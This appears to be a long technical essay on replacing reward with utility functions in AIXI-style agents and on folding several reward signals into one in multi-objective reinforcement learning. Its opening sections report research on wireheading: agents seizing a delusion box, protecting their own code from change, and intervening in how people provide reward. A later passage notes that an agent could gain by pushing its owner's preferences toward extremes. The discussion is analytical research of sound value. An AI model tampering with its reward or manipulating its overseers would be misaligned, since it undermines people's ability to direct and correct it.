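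Ring and Orseau argue for these results without fully proving them, but the reasoning is simple and hard to fault for utilities that depend only on observations. They also considered environments that can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because once it has set the box to give a reward of 1, it can lose reward only if its code changes.

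*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) traces the problem to what an agent can learn from a reward. Suppose people send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent may conclude that its goal is to bring about that state, or that its goal is to have the reward sent, and no observation can refute the second conclusion. An agent that takes the second conclusion seriously has a reason to interfere with how people provide the reward. The paper marks a considerable change of emphasis for Hutter, who had originally presented the reward channel as a way for people to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

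These arguments concern ideal agents that choose the action that maximises the signal they expect to receive. Training a system on rewards does not necessarily produce such an agent. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay on AI alignment, warns that the utility function a trained agent actually pursues can differ from the reward signal.

### Utilities that the agent works out for itself

Ring and Orseau's fourth agent seeks knowledge, so it does not keep using the delusion box. It would learn nothing about the world outside the box from a sequence it had chosen itself. The agent comes from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011), which describes an agent that explores its world without a teacher. The utility of a history is minus the probability the agent originally gave it, so the agent seeks out what it did not expect. Suppose one lever always turns on a green light, and another turns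 on one of four colours, which the agent considers equally likely. Pulling the first lever has a utility of −1 and pulling the second −1/4, so the agent pulls the second.

The knowledge-seeking agent clearly pursues a goal without a reward channel. But if it models the world with deterministic programs, as in Ring and Orseau's setting, it might watch fair coin tosses forever, because each toss rules out about half the weight of the remaining programs.

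Daniel Dewey wanted agents that could take on goals people care about, and his *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed the observation-utility maximiser. A reward maximiser predicts the reward it will receive under each plan. Dewey's agent predicts what will happen under each plan and scores the result with its current utility function. If one plan is to rewrite the utility function so that everything gets full marks, the agent scores that plan with its current function, under which the plan achieves nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which describes the design under Dewey's name for it, says that a reward maximiser keeps working against every safeguard, but that with the change of design "the problem vanishes".

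Dewey's agent does not need to know the right utility function in advance. It has a pool of candidates and gives each a probability that depends on the history so far. The value of a history h is then the average over the candidates:

value of h = Σ P(U given h) × U(h)

Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to its owner wanting tea and wanting coffee, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Guessing has an expected value of 0.5. If asking settles the question but reduces the value by 0.1, asking first is worth 0.9, so the robot asks. It uses the owner's answer as evidence about which drink the owner wants. By contrast, a robot rewarded for hearing "thank you" would try to hear those words regardless of what caused them.

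The weak point is the rule that sets the probabilities, since the designer has to specify what counts as evidence about the right utility. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a drug that makes people want only the drug. An agent that learns its utility from what people want might give them the drug to make its job easier.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) keeps a reward signal but similarly treats it as evidence about the true utility function, and restricts which actions the agent may choose. In its chess example, an agent with a utility function over the state of the board tries to reach a winning position, while an agent that maximises reward tries to make its sensors report the maximum reward.

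### Hibbard's model-based utilities

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from his own motives. His dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he counts them as reasonably happy. He bases this on his internal model of the world, not on what he can see or hear at that moment. He proposes that an agent do the same. It would first find the most probable model of its environment, given everything it has done and observed. It would then compute its utility from the state of the world according to that model, averaging over the possible states if it is unsure.

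One of his examples has a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch's present position. It watches the switch on a display, which it can also set to whatever it likes. If it keeps watching, it can predict the switch correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average utility of 0.875. The agent leaves the display alone because taking it over would make it lose track of the switch and lower its average to 0.5.

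This does not contradict Ring and Orseau, because Hibbard's utility depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. An agent that remembers setting the display knows the display is no longer evidence about the switch. A utility that depended only on what the display showed could not use that memory.

Hibbard gives two worked examples but no general proof, and he points out an exception. If the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned it perfectly, the utility gives the agent no reason to keep observing. The designer must also describe what matters before the agent has learned anything. A utility such as "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent's eventual model contains something that matches John Smith and his health. Even then, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes, the learned model is an approximation, so a utility computed from it only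 approximates what the designers intended.

Matching gets harder when the agent changes its view of what the world is made of. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an agent whose utility depends on temperature, but which may later come to describe the world as moving atoms. If the agent knows how the motion of atoms determines temperature, it can translate its old utility into the new terms. Without a translation, it cannot evaluate anything in its new model.

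A reward signal seems to avoid these difficulties, since the designer doesn't have to describe the world in advance. Hibbard replies that relying on the signal assumes that the environment's rewards accurately reflect what the agent should do, which is already substantial knowledge about the environment. This is a good reply for agents operating in the real world, but it is weaker against the universal intelligence measure, where the tester chooses the environments and the rewards define success.

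### Utility over the world and utility over percepts

By 2012 several writers had replaced AIXI's reward sum with a more general function. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) applied a utility function to complete sequences of perceptions, and the online post *universal agents and utility functions* applied one to whole histories, including the agent's actions. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen objected that a utility over histories still depends on what the agent can see, not on what happens outside it. Such a utility could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any flaw in the list of penalties.

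Mennen's alternative, from December 2012, makes use of the fact that AIXI's hypotheses are programs. Each program q that agrees with the history is a possible account of the whole world, including the parts the agent never sees. Together with the agent's actions y, it determines everything that happens. Mennen therefore defines the utility on the program and the actions, and scores a plan by

Σ 2^(−length of q) × U(q, y)

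Replacing reward with a utility function U requires only a small change to AIXI. AIXI's formula contains a sum over programs, and the rewards can be moved inside that sum without changing the result. Mennen moves them there and then replaces them with U. U must be bounded, or the sum might not converge. For example, if U doubled with each extra bit of program length, it would exactly cancel the programs' weights, which halve with each bit.

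Suppose two programs produce the same observations whatever the agent does. The first describes a world with real apples, and the second describes a world with only pictures of apples. The first program is 10 bits long and the second is 12, so the first has four times the weight. If these are the only candidates left, the agent gives the world with real apples a probability of 0.8, and no observation will change that. Mennen's U can be 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, while a utility over percepts has to be the same in both because the histories are identical.

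The gap is narrower than it looks because that number can be 0.8. In general, one can define a utility on histories as the average of U over all the programs that agree with the history, weighted by their probability. Every policy has the same expected utility as before, by the ordinary rules of probability. An agent with fixed initial beliefs can therefore replace a utility over the world with one over its own actions and observations. If that utility is continuous, someone could give it to the agent as reward. Like the payment rules, this argument is a derivation.

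The swap loses the separation between goals and beliefs. If the agent had initially given the two programs equal weight, the same history would be worth 0.5 instead of 0.8, although the agent would still want real apples just as much. A designer who gives the second kind of utility as reward therefore has to build the agent's beliefs into the reward. The post *Utility versus Reward function*, which defines reward on past actions and observations and utility on states of the world, calls the equivalence between them "partial". *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* defines something in between, a reward that the agent never perceives but can estimate by experiment, though the experiment may have a downside.

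Mennen writes that with his formula there is "no danger of the agent wireheading", meaning taking control of its own reward. That is fair for the formula itself, which contains no reward signal to control. But U has to detect apples in every program that might be the world, however strangely written, and Mennen does not explain how to define such a function. Hibbard's descriptions, which the agent matches to parts of its learned model, address this problem more directly.

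### Wyeth and Hutter's utility-based AIXI

In December 2025, Cole Wyeth and Hutter treated the subject with more mathematical rigor in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In their framework, environments may emit observations without rewards. The designer supplies a utility function u on histories, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected u under AIXI's usual mixture of environments. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which u is the discounted sum of rewards. Part of their motive is safety, since they would like a utility function that a user can specify.

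Not every utility function has a best policy. In their example, the agent gets a payment only the first time it takes action 1, and if that happens at step t, the payment is 1 − 1/t. Taking the action at step 2 earns 0.5, and taking it at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always increases the payment, but an agent that never takes the action earns nothing. Mennen had given essentially the same example in 2012 and noticed that his own agent would end up with 0, because at every step it would see that it could do better by waiting.

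Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring u to be continuous, the same condition required for the payment rule. The utility in the example is not continuous. For the first 999,999 steps, a history in which the agent acts at step one million is identical to the history in which it never acts, yet the first history is worth almost 1 and the second is worth 0. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy exists whenever u is continuous. Mennen reached a similar result for his version. As a fallback for other utilities, he suggested choosing a policy at the start whose value is very close to the best attainable, and sticking to it.

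A continuous utility function always has a best policy, but some discontinuous ones do too. For example, the utility function that forbids pressing the red button is discontinuous, and its best policy is never to press it. A designer can therefore define an agent that maximises such a utility, even though the rule for assigning rewards would never give that agent any reward.

Another difficulty is that some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite history. Some programs print observations for a while and then print nothing more, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. This causes no obvious trouble for rewards, because one can add up those received before the program stopped printing, but someone using a general utility function has to decide what value to give an unfinished history.

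When a hypothesis stops making predictions, researchers have usually treated this as the agent's death. The designer then has to assign a utility to each finite history as well as each infinite one. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program's output tends to end when the agent dies. They suggest that the end of the output could instead represent ignorance, with the hypothesis making no prediction about what comes next. For this case, they examine a cautious rule that gives the unfinished history the lowest utility among its possible continuations.

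The choice can reverse an agent's decision. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). If the ending is treated as death, always taking action 1 has an expected value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Always taking action 2 has an expected value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1.

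The cautious rule changes the ranking. The smallest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, made up of a guaranteed 1 and 1/3 for the extra rewards the agent expects before the predictions stop. Although the rule is designed to be pessimistic, it favours the dangerous action because it leaves out the possibility that rewards stop altogether.

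If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation yields no reward, just as death does. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the cautious rule then gives the same value function as ordinary AIXI. The reward-based version therefore already involved a choice between the two readings, but the choice didn't affect the values.

The choice also means that the rewards always follow the cautious rule. If a history stops, the agent keeps the reward it has received so far, which equals the lowest utility still attainable at that point minus the lowest attainable at the start. A designer may want an agent to regard stopping after a finished job as a complete success, even though continuing might ruin the result. A utility function on finite histories can express this, but these rewards cannot, because they exclude any utility the agent could still have lost by continuing.

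The cautious rule has the technical advantage that if a program can approximate the utility and the probabilities from below, it can also approximate the resulting value from below. This is not true in general when the end counts as death. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. They describe their analysis as exploratory and leave the interpretation open.

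### Weighting goals separately in the intelligence measure

If environments emit only observations, the universal intelligence measure needs goals from somewhere else. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, an online discussion, suggested averaging over utility functions, with simpler functions counting more. The tester would not have to know what the agent itself wanted. With V(π, μ, u) for the expected utility of policy π in environment μ, the measure would become

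Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) 2^(−K(u)) V(π, μ, u)

where the sum runs over all pairs of an environment and a utility function.

Taken literally, this measure doesn't work. The agent receives no reward or other information about the goal, so it behaves the same way whichever u the tester uses. Adding up its weighted scores on all the goals is then the same as scoring it once on their weighted average. Suppose the only two goals in the Two Coins Game are to guess right and to guess wrong, with equal weight. A policy that is right with probability p scores p on the first goal and 1 − p on the second, so every agent averages 1/2, however intelligent it is.

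Legg and Hutter's measure therefore used reward both to score the agent and to convey the task to it. A measure without reward has to convey the task in some other way. Goertzel's version gives the agent the goal as an input. Alternatively, the tester could score a design that takes a utility function as a parameter, such as Wyeth and Hutter's, and supply a different utility function for each test. If the utility functions are suitable and the tester gives environments the same weights as the design's own mixture does, Wyeth and Hutter's design gets the highest score however the tester weights the goals, because it does as well as possible on each goal separately. The goal weights still affect how all lower-scoring agents rank.

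Separate weights can also change how much each goal counts. Suppose a world takes 10 bits to describe, and a goal takes 20 bits on its own but only 4 bits given the world's description, because it refers to objects in that world. As a single environment with a built-in reward, the pair takes about 14 bits. With separate weights it counts as 30 bits, so its weight falls by a factor of about 65,000. Goals that refer to the details of a particular world, as most human goals do, would count for less. A tester could avoid this by weighting goals by their simplicity given each world, or by choosing the weights directly.

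Neither approach removes the arbitrariness. Hibbard proved in his 2008 paper that for any environment, there is a reference machine that gives it a weight of one half and gives all the others combined as little weight as one likes. The same construction works for goals. Weighting goals separately from environments at least makes such a choice easier to see, because a tester who favours one goal has to do so in the weights for goals.

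One commenter in the online discussion raised a different objection, that people's preferences are about states of the world, which an agent often cannot fully observe. This is much less of a problem for the tester, who has the program that runs the environment and can inspect its state. The tester can therefore score what happened and ignore what the agent saw. Suppose an environment contains a delusion box and allows a reward of up to 2^(−k) in round k, which keeps the total within Legg and Hutter's cap. Their original measure gives the maximum score to an agent that uses the box to show itself the largest reward in every round. If the tester instead uses the program's state to count the apples collected, the same agent scores zero unless it has also collected some.

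## Constructions that fold several reward signals into one

Suppose an animal receives two numbers at each step, one for food and one for water, and both count towards how well it is doing. If food stays as its reward and water becomes an observation, it will drink only when drinking helps it eat. Similarly, the player of the Two Coins Game would guess quickly only if speed earned dollars. The reduction therefore also needs a rule that computes a new reward from both numbers.

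Let x₁, ..., xₘ be the signals that arrive at one step, and let o be the rest of the agent's input. The folded environment sends the agent

observation = (o, x₁, ..., xₘ)

reward = f(all actions and observations so far)

The designer fixes the rule f before the agent starts. The rule can be as simple as x₁ + x₂, or it can depend on everything that has happened. It can run as part of the environment, like Legg and Hutter's goal system. Researchers who study agents with several rewards use the term "scalarisation" for turning those rewards into one number.

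### Carrying information and ranking outcomes

Folding several reward signals into one does two separate things. It gives the agent the information in the signals, which observations can always do, and it ranks the outcomes so that the agent has a reason to prefer one over another, which only the rule f does.

Suppose the animal's food reserve is 2 and its water reserve is 8 on one day, and the values are swapped on another. If the animal receives only their sum, it gets 10 on both days and can't tell whether to look for nuts or a stream. It might work out which it needs by remembering its meals, but not if heat or illness has drained one reserve without its noticing. If its observation includes both reserves, it can see which one is low, even if its reward is still a single number.

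The simulated forager in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026) has separate observation channels for hunger, thirst and suffocation, as well as for its position and the resource it has found. Its food and water reserves each fall by one unit per step, and it dies if either reaches zero. An "attentive" version, which divides a fixed budget of sensory precision unevenly among the channels, survived 41% of trials. A version that divided the same budget evenly had a lower survival rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 24%. Separate information about each need can therefore be valuable even when survival is the only measure of success.

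Observations alone don't determine what the animal should aim for. An outcome with 4 units of food and 4 of water, written (4, 4), is better than (3, 4) because it has more food and no less water. But (4, 4) is neither better nor worse than (10, 0) until we specify how food trades off against water. Without such a rule, an environment with two rewards doesn't yet define a best policy, so the folded environment can't be equivalent to it.

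### Three plans and a weighted sum

The animal can spend its day in one of three places. The forest yields 10 units of food and no water, the river yields 10 of water and no food, and the meadow yields 4 of each. An animal that needs both should go to the meadow.

The most common way to combine several reward signals into one is a weighted sum. Suppose a forest provides 10 units of food and no water, a river provides 10 units of water and no food, and a meadow provides 4 units of each. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the forest scores 10w, the river scores 10(1 − w) and the meadow always scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the forest or the river always scores at least 5, and the meadow never scores highest.

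| Plan | Totals (food, water) | Equal weights | Food 0.7, water 0.3 | Smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | (10, 0) | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| River | (0, 10) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Meadow | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Weights that add up to something other than 1 don't help, because they multiply all three scores by the same factor. Negative weights can make the meadow score highest, but only because food and water then count against a place, and the meadow has the least of them.

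The meadow loses because it yields too little, not because it is balanced. If it yielded 6 of each, equal weights would choose it. On a graph of food against water, (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). No weighted sum can select a plan below such a line, however much the owner prefers it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives a commercial example. A mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The company may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, although no weighting of the two minerals selects it.

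If the company sells everything on an open market, a weighted sum with the prices as weights is exactly right. The designer can then easily fold the signals into one by taking their weighted sum at each step and giving it to the agent immediately as its reward. These rewards add up to the weighted total, and *AETDICE* (2026) notes that the weighted sum can be taken before or after averaging over chance with the same result. The agent doesn't need to see the separate signals, though they may help it predict what comes next. So the claim of mathematical equivalence holds most cleanly for goals in which a unit of each good is always worth the same amount of the others. Hunger and thirst don't meet this condition, since no amount of food makes up for having no water.

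### Scoring the smaller total

A different rule does select the meadow. It totals the food and the water separately over the day and takes the smaller total as the score. The forest and the river score 0, and the meadow scores 4. The designer gives no reward during the day and gives the score as the reward at the end. This is an ordinary single reward, and an agent that maximises it goes to the meadow.

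It matters when the rule is applied. Suppose the animal in the meadow alternates between eating and drinking, so that each step brings either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The smaller number is 0 at every step, so a designer who applied the rule at each step and added up the results would give the meadow a total of 0, the same as the forest and the river. If each step brought (1, 1) instead, four steps would score 4. The score would depend on whether the animal ate and drank in the same step, which the designer would not have intended.

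Some goals do call for a rule at each step. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises disproportionately with the force of an impact, so many gentle bumps are less dangerous than one violent crash with the same total force. A designer should therefore convert each impact into a risk before adding up the risks.

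Giving the whole score as reward at the end relies on not discounting, as do the earlier rules for turning a utility into rewards. With discounting, the agent might prefer a worse day that ended sooner. The designer could also use the earlier rules to give the score gradually.

### Running totals as added state

An agent that wants to maximise the smaller of its food and water totals has to know how much of each it already has. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must choose between receiving (4, 4) and (0, 5) when its totals so far are either (3, 3) or (5, 0).

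The better choice between (4, 4) and (0, 5) depends on the rewards the agent already has. If it has (3, 3), taking (4, 4) brings it to (7, 7), which scores 7, while taking (0, 5) brings it to (3, 8), which scores only 3. If it has (5, 0), taking (4, 4) brings it to (9, 4), which scores 4, while taking (0, 5) brings it to (5, 5), which scores 5.

This is a problem for much of reinforcement learning. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation is the reward for the next step plus the value of the situation that follows. An agent using this equation can ignore what it has already earned, because past reward adds the same amount to every option. Under the smaller-total rule, however, past reward can change which option is best. Judged by future reward alone, (4, 4) scores 4 and (0, 5) scores 0, so the agent would always take (4, 4), even when it started from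 (5, 0) and (0, 5) would be better. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason why many reinforcement learning methods don't work with rules other than weighted sums.

In Legg and Hutter's model the difficulty disappears, because a policy can use the whole history. If the history contains every food and water signal, the agent can add them up. For a practical agent that sees only the current state of its environment, the designer can make the running totals part of that state. The Bellman equation then applies again, but the agent has more states to learn about. If each total can be any whole number from 0 to 10, each location becomes as many as 121 states.

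Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop the general theory of this device. They call the running total "stock", a term that covers a single number or a list of several, such as one for food and one for water. With a discount factor γ, the agent updates its stock c after each reward r by

new c = (c + r)/γ

The division keeps past and future rewards on the same scale. Suppose γ is 0.8, the stock starts at 0 and the first reward is 4. The new stock is 4/0.8 = 5. If G is the discounted sum of the remaining rewards, the agent's return from the start is 4 + 0.8G, which equals 0.8 × (5 + G). To compare possible futures, the agent needs only its current stock and the G of each future, so it can forget the order in which its earlier rewards arrived.

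This works for many rules but not for all. Ávila Pires and colleagues give conditions under which an agent can find a best policy by looking one step ahead at a time. For a rule that scores each return and then averages the scores over chance, multiplying every return by the discount factor must not change which prospects the rule prefers. If runs can go on forever, it is enough to add a second condition, that a small change in the returns changes the score by at most a proportionate amount. Nobody knows whether this second condition is necessary.

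The smaller-total rule passes both tests. Multiplying both totals by 0.8 multiplies the smaller one by 0.8, so the ranking stays the same, and adding a little food or water never raises the score by more than the amount added. A rule that gives 1 if both totals exceed 5 and 0 otherwise fails both tests. For example, totals of (6, 6) score 1, but multiplying them by 0.8 gives (4.8, 4.8), which scores 0. For such a rule, the guarantee holds only for runs of limited length without discounting, where every rule of this kind works.

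Ávila Pires and colleagues also show how to turn these problems into ordinary reward problems by designing a suitable reward on the enlarged state, which is a practical form of the folding construction. One application is homeostatic regulation, in which the agent tries to keep several totals near targets, as a body does. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, cite the method as a way to express goals such as keeping a total within a range, which would be awkward for an agent that only maximized the total.

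### When the signals stop

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) describe a drawback of running totals that they say researchers had overlooked. An agent whose policy depends on running totals still needs the separate reward signals after training to update them, whereas an agent trained on a single ordinary reward no longer needs that reward, as long as its policy and environment stay fixed.

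This can be expensive. Robots that learn to fold clothes or handle liquids may rely on a camera to see, while thermal cameras, motion capture and other instruments measure their success during training. An ordinary robot can work without those instruments after training, but one that follows the smaller-total rule still needs them unless it works in a setting where its current state already determines its totals.

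In Vamplew and Foale's example, an agent first receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, then chooses which of the two to receive next. If it can see the first reward, it picks the other one, ends with (4, 4) and always scores 4. If it can't, it guesses right half the time and averages 2.

A designer might replace the missing signals with a model that predicts them. But the model's best prediction here is the average of the first step, (2, 2), which doesn't indicate which good the agent lacks. If there were also a safe route worth (3, 3), an agent without the signals should take it and score 3, while an agent with them should not. Vamplew and Foale conclude that a designer who knows the signals will be missing later should train the agent on the model's predictions from the start.

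The claim that extra rewards can go "in the sensory channels" therefore holds only if the agent keeps receiving them there after training, even if the reward itself has stopped.

### A coin flip between the forest and the river

So far we have applied the rule to a single day's totals. Applying it to averages gives a different answer. Suppose the animal flips a fair coin and goes to the forest on heads and to the river on tails. On average it gets 5 units of food and 5 of water, so the smaller average is 5, which is higher than the meadow's 4. But on any single day the animal gets (10, 0) or (0, 10), so the smaller total is 0.

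The multi-objective literature has a name for each way of scoring. Roijers and colleagues distinguished them, and Hayes and colleagues describe them as optimising "the expected utility of the returns" and "the utility of expected returns". In the notation of the smaller-total rule, with F for total food and W for total water, they are

expected utility of returns = E[min(F, W)]

utility of expected returns = min(E[F], E[W])

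where E means the average over chance. For the coin flip, the first is 0 and the second is 5. For the meadow, both are 4. With a weighted sum in place of the minimum, the two criteria would always agree.

A single reward can express the first criterion, because the designer can set it to min(F, W) at the end of each day, but it cannot express the second. Suppose some reward gives the forest an expected total of a and the river an expected total of b. The coin flip then has an expected total of (a + b)/2, which is never more than the larger of a and b. At best, if a equals b, the flip ties with both plans, so going to the forest every day gets the same expected reward even though it scores 0 on the second criterion.

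The argument applies to any reward, no matter how much history it depends on. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, state that, in general, every goal that consists of maximising a single expected reward has a best policy that doesn't randomise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace this property to a condition on preferences called independence, which the theorems on reward make precise.

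Whether this failure occurs depends on the agent's options. Roijers and colleagues separate the two criteria with an example in which one action leads by chance to (3, 0) or (0, 3) at each later step, and the other leads to (1, 1). Their rule multiplies the two totals. Without discounting and with only one later step, the gamble averages (1.5, 1.5) and scores 2.25 on the second criterion, against 1 for the safe action. A single reward can reproduce this choice by giving 1 for either result of the gamble and 0 for (1, 1), because the agent cannot choose (3, 0) or (0, 3) directly. The animal, however, can walk straight to the forest or the river, so no single reward makes it strictly prefer the coin.

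### Which criterion people want

The choice between the criteria depends on how the outcomes affect people. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer who lets early arrivals make up for late ones, so the average matters. The other is fined for each late arrival and has to care about every journey. Medical treatment is an even clearer case for scoring each outcome separately. Roijers and colleagues describe a policy that gives one patient full relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither, which might look excellent on average even though each patient would have reason to complain.

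Yet researchers have mostly studied the utility of expected returns, a criterion that a single reward can't express. Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on sequential decisions with several rewards that used the other criterion, the expected utility of returns, and Hayes and colleagues still called it "extensively understudied" seven years later. This focus makes the gap between one reward and several look wider than it often is in practice.

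When averages matter because the agent will repeat a task many times, a single reward can often express the goal if it depends on a longer history. Suppose the animal can store food and water, and its owner scores it by whichever total is smaller after two days. Alternating between the forest and the river gives (10, 10), which scores 10. Two days in the meadow give (8, 8), which scores 8. Flipping a coin each morning scores 0 half the time, when the animal goes to the same place twice, and 10 otherwise, for an average of 5. A single reward given after the second day therefore favours alternation, which guarantees the average of (5, 5) a day that the coin gives only in expectation.

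Over 100 days, alternating scores 500 and flipping a coin averages about 460. The coin gets closer to alternation as the number of days grows but never overtakes it. The longer history doesn't help an owner who wants the coin flip on a single occasion, perhaps because a fair chance seems valuable in itself. It also doesn't help if the animal dies of thirst after one dry day, but then nobody should want the coin flip either.

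A goal can also involve several timescales. Mertens and colleagues imagine a company that has to assign three workers to three jobs with toxic substances every day for a month. The harm depends on the dose in a single day, the total over the month and the long-run average, and it doesn't rise in proportion to the dose. Daily harm increases most steeply around a dose of 25, and monthly harm around 400. Ignoring random variation, the most skilled worker receives 17.5 a day from the most toxic job, which is below 25 but adds up to 525 over 30 days, well above 400. If the next most skilled worker takes over on some days, the first worker's monthly total falls, but the second worker receives 28 on each of those days, which is above 25.

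Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods handle only one of these timescales at a time. Despite this gap in the methods, a designer can fold the daily and monthly effects into one reward by subtracting the day's harm every evening and the month's harm on its last day. The long-run effects can be included too if the rule scores each worker's actual exposure over a career, though this requires a very long history. They can't be included if the rule scores an average over careers that might have happened.

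### Weights that are unknown or change

The weights given to different rewards may need to change as people's preferences or prices change. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that tries to reduce both travel time and pollution. The operator has to buy pollution credits, whose price changes constantly. The observation can include the current price along with the travel times and emissions. The reward is then the negative of the sum of the delay cost and the emissions multiplied by that price. The rule for calculating the reward stays fixed because the changing weight is one of its inputs.

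In the animal example, a similar agent would observe the weight w on food and learn to go to the forest when w is above 0.5 and to the river when w is below 0.5. Researchers in multi-objective learning often get the same result by computing in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible weight. In this example, the set needs only the forest and the river. If the owner might also adopt the smaller-total rule for a single day, the set also needs the meadow.

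Suppose instead that the agent never finds out the weights, and thinks it equally likely that only food counts or that only water counts. The forest and the river are then each worth 5 on average, and the meadow is still worth 4. Uncertainty about the weights doesn't make the agent seek a balance, because averaging two weighted sums gives another weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues report that, more generally, the weights act like the agent's beliefs about which of several objectives is the true one. The agent has a reason to wait or ask only if it expects to learn the weights.

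Someone outside the agent also has to set the weights. With weight w on food, the best plan earns the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w). That is 5 when the owner cares equally about both goods and 10 when the owner cares about only one. An agent that could influence the owner's opinion would therefore gain by making it more extreme. This isn't much of a worry in the transport example if the operator is too small to affect the price of pollution credits, but it is more of a worry when the weights come from a person the agent talks to every day.

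In other cases nobody can state the weights at all. Roijers and colleagues describe a committee that disagrees about how much a beautiful view is worth when a new train line would save time but spoil it. They argue that people find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among real alternatives. A system could show the committee several complete plans and let it pick one. It is easy to write a reward that favours the chosen plan afterwards, but by then it is too late to help with the decision, which was the difficult part.

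Hayes and colleagues also object that engineers who adjust a single reward until the behaviour looks acceptable are settling trade-offs that may be for a government or a patient to decide. The resulting behaviour is also hard to explain. Asked why it broke a vase, a robot with one value for each plan might report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. A robot with a separate estimate for each objective could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then object to the estimate or to the priority given to the dog. Putting the separate signals into the observation isn't enough to provide this explanation, because the agent still estimates only the total reward. The designer would also have to make it predict each signal separately.

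Ávila Pires and colleagues offer another way to adjust a goal, which is to change the agent's initial stock from zero. For example, an agent whose objective is to bring its stock plus its future return close to zero will aim for a return of 7 if it starts with a stock of −7. They used this to make one trained agent aim for various scores in the video game Pong. As with weights, the user chooses the starting stock, and the agent treats it as part of its situation.

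For a single reward to stand in for several signals, all of the following have to hold:

- The agent observes every signal that its best policy depends on, or can work it out from its history, and this continues after training.
- A person or institution supplies a rule that gives every possible history a number. If the weights vary, the agent observes them but doesn't control them.
- The rule scores what actually happens in each run, and chance enters only when the agent averages those scores.
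- The agent can keep running totals, or whatever else the rule needs from the past. A weighted sum with fixed weights needs no such memory.
- The payments in each run add up to the rule's score after any discounting, apart from a constant that is the same for every policy.

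## Theorems on when a single reward number is enough

Combining several signals into one reward requires a rule that assigns a number to every possible history. Some preferences don't fit any such rule. Theorists have proved which preferences do, and for which of those a reward that depends only on the latest step is enough.

Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that everything we mean by "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single received number. Bowling and colleagues connect this hypothesis to the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy and Sutton are both right, any system that can maximise any reward is intelligent, and a definition of intelligence based on reward leaves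 out no goals.

### Goals as preferences

The hypothesis is too vague to prove or refute until someone defines "goal". If a goal is a particular way of behaving, the hypothesis is trivially true in many cases. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) considers a goal that prescribes one action in each state. A reward of +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other expresses this goal. But whoever writes this reward must already know what the agent should do in every state, so the agent has little left to work out.

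Bowling and colleagues instead define a goal as a set of preferences about what happens. Their histories contain observations and actions but no rewards, because the theorem has to derive rewards from the preferences. Since actions often have uncertain results, the preferences compare probability distributions over histories. For example, someone might compare a taxi that has a 90% chance of arriving on time with a train that always arrives ten minutes late.

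These preferences don't depend on the environment, which only determines which distributions the agent can produce. One policy is better than another if the distribution it produces is always preferred beyond some length of history. The hypothesis is then the precise claim that for any such preferences, there is a reward whose expected total ranks policies in the same order.

### The four axioms

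A single number cannot represent all preferences, but it can represent those that satisfy four axioms published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Bowling and colleagues illustrate some of these axioms with an apple, a banana and chocolate.

- **Completeness.** Offered an apple or a banana, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Indifference is allowed, but having no view is not.
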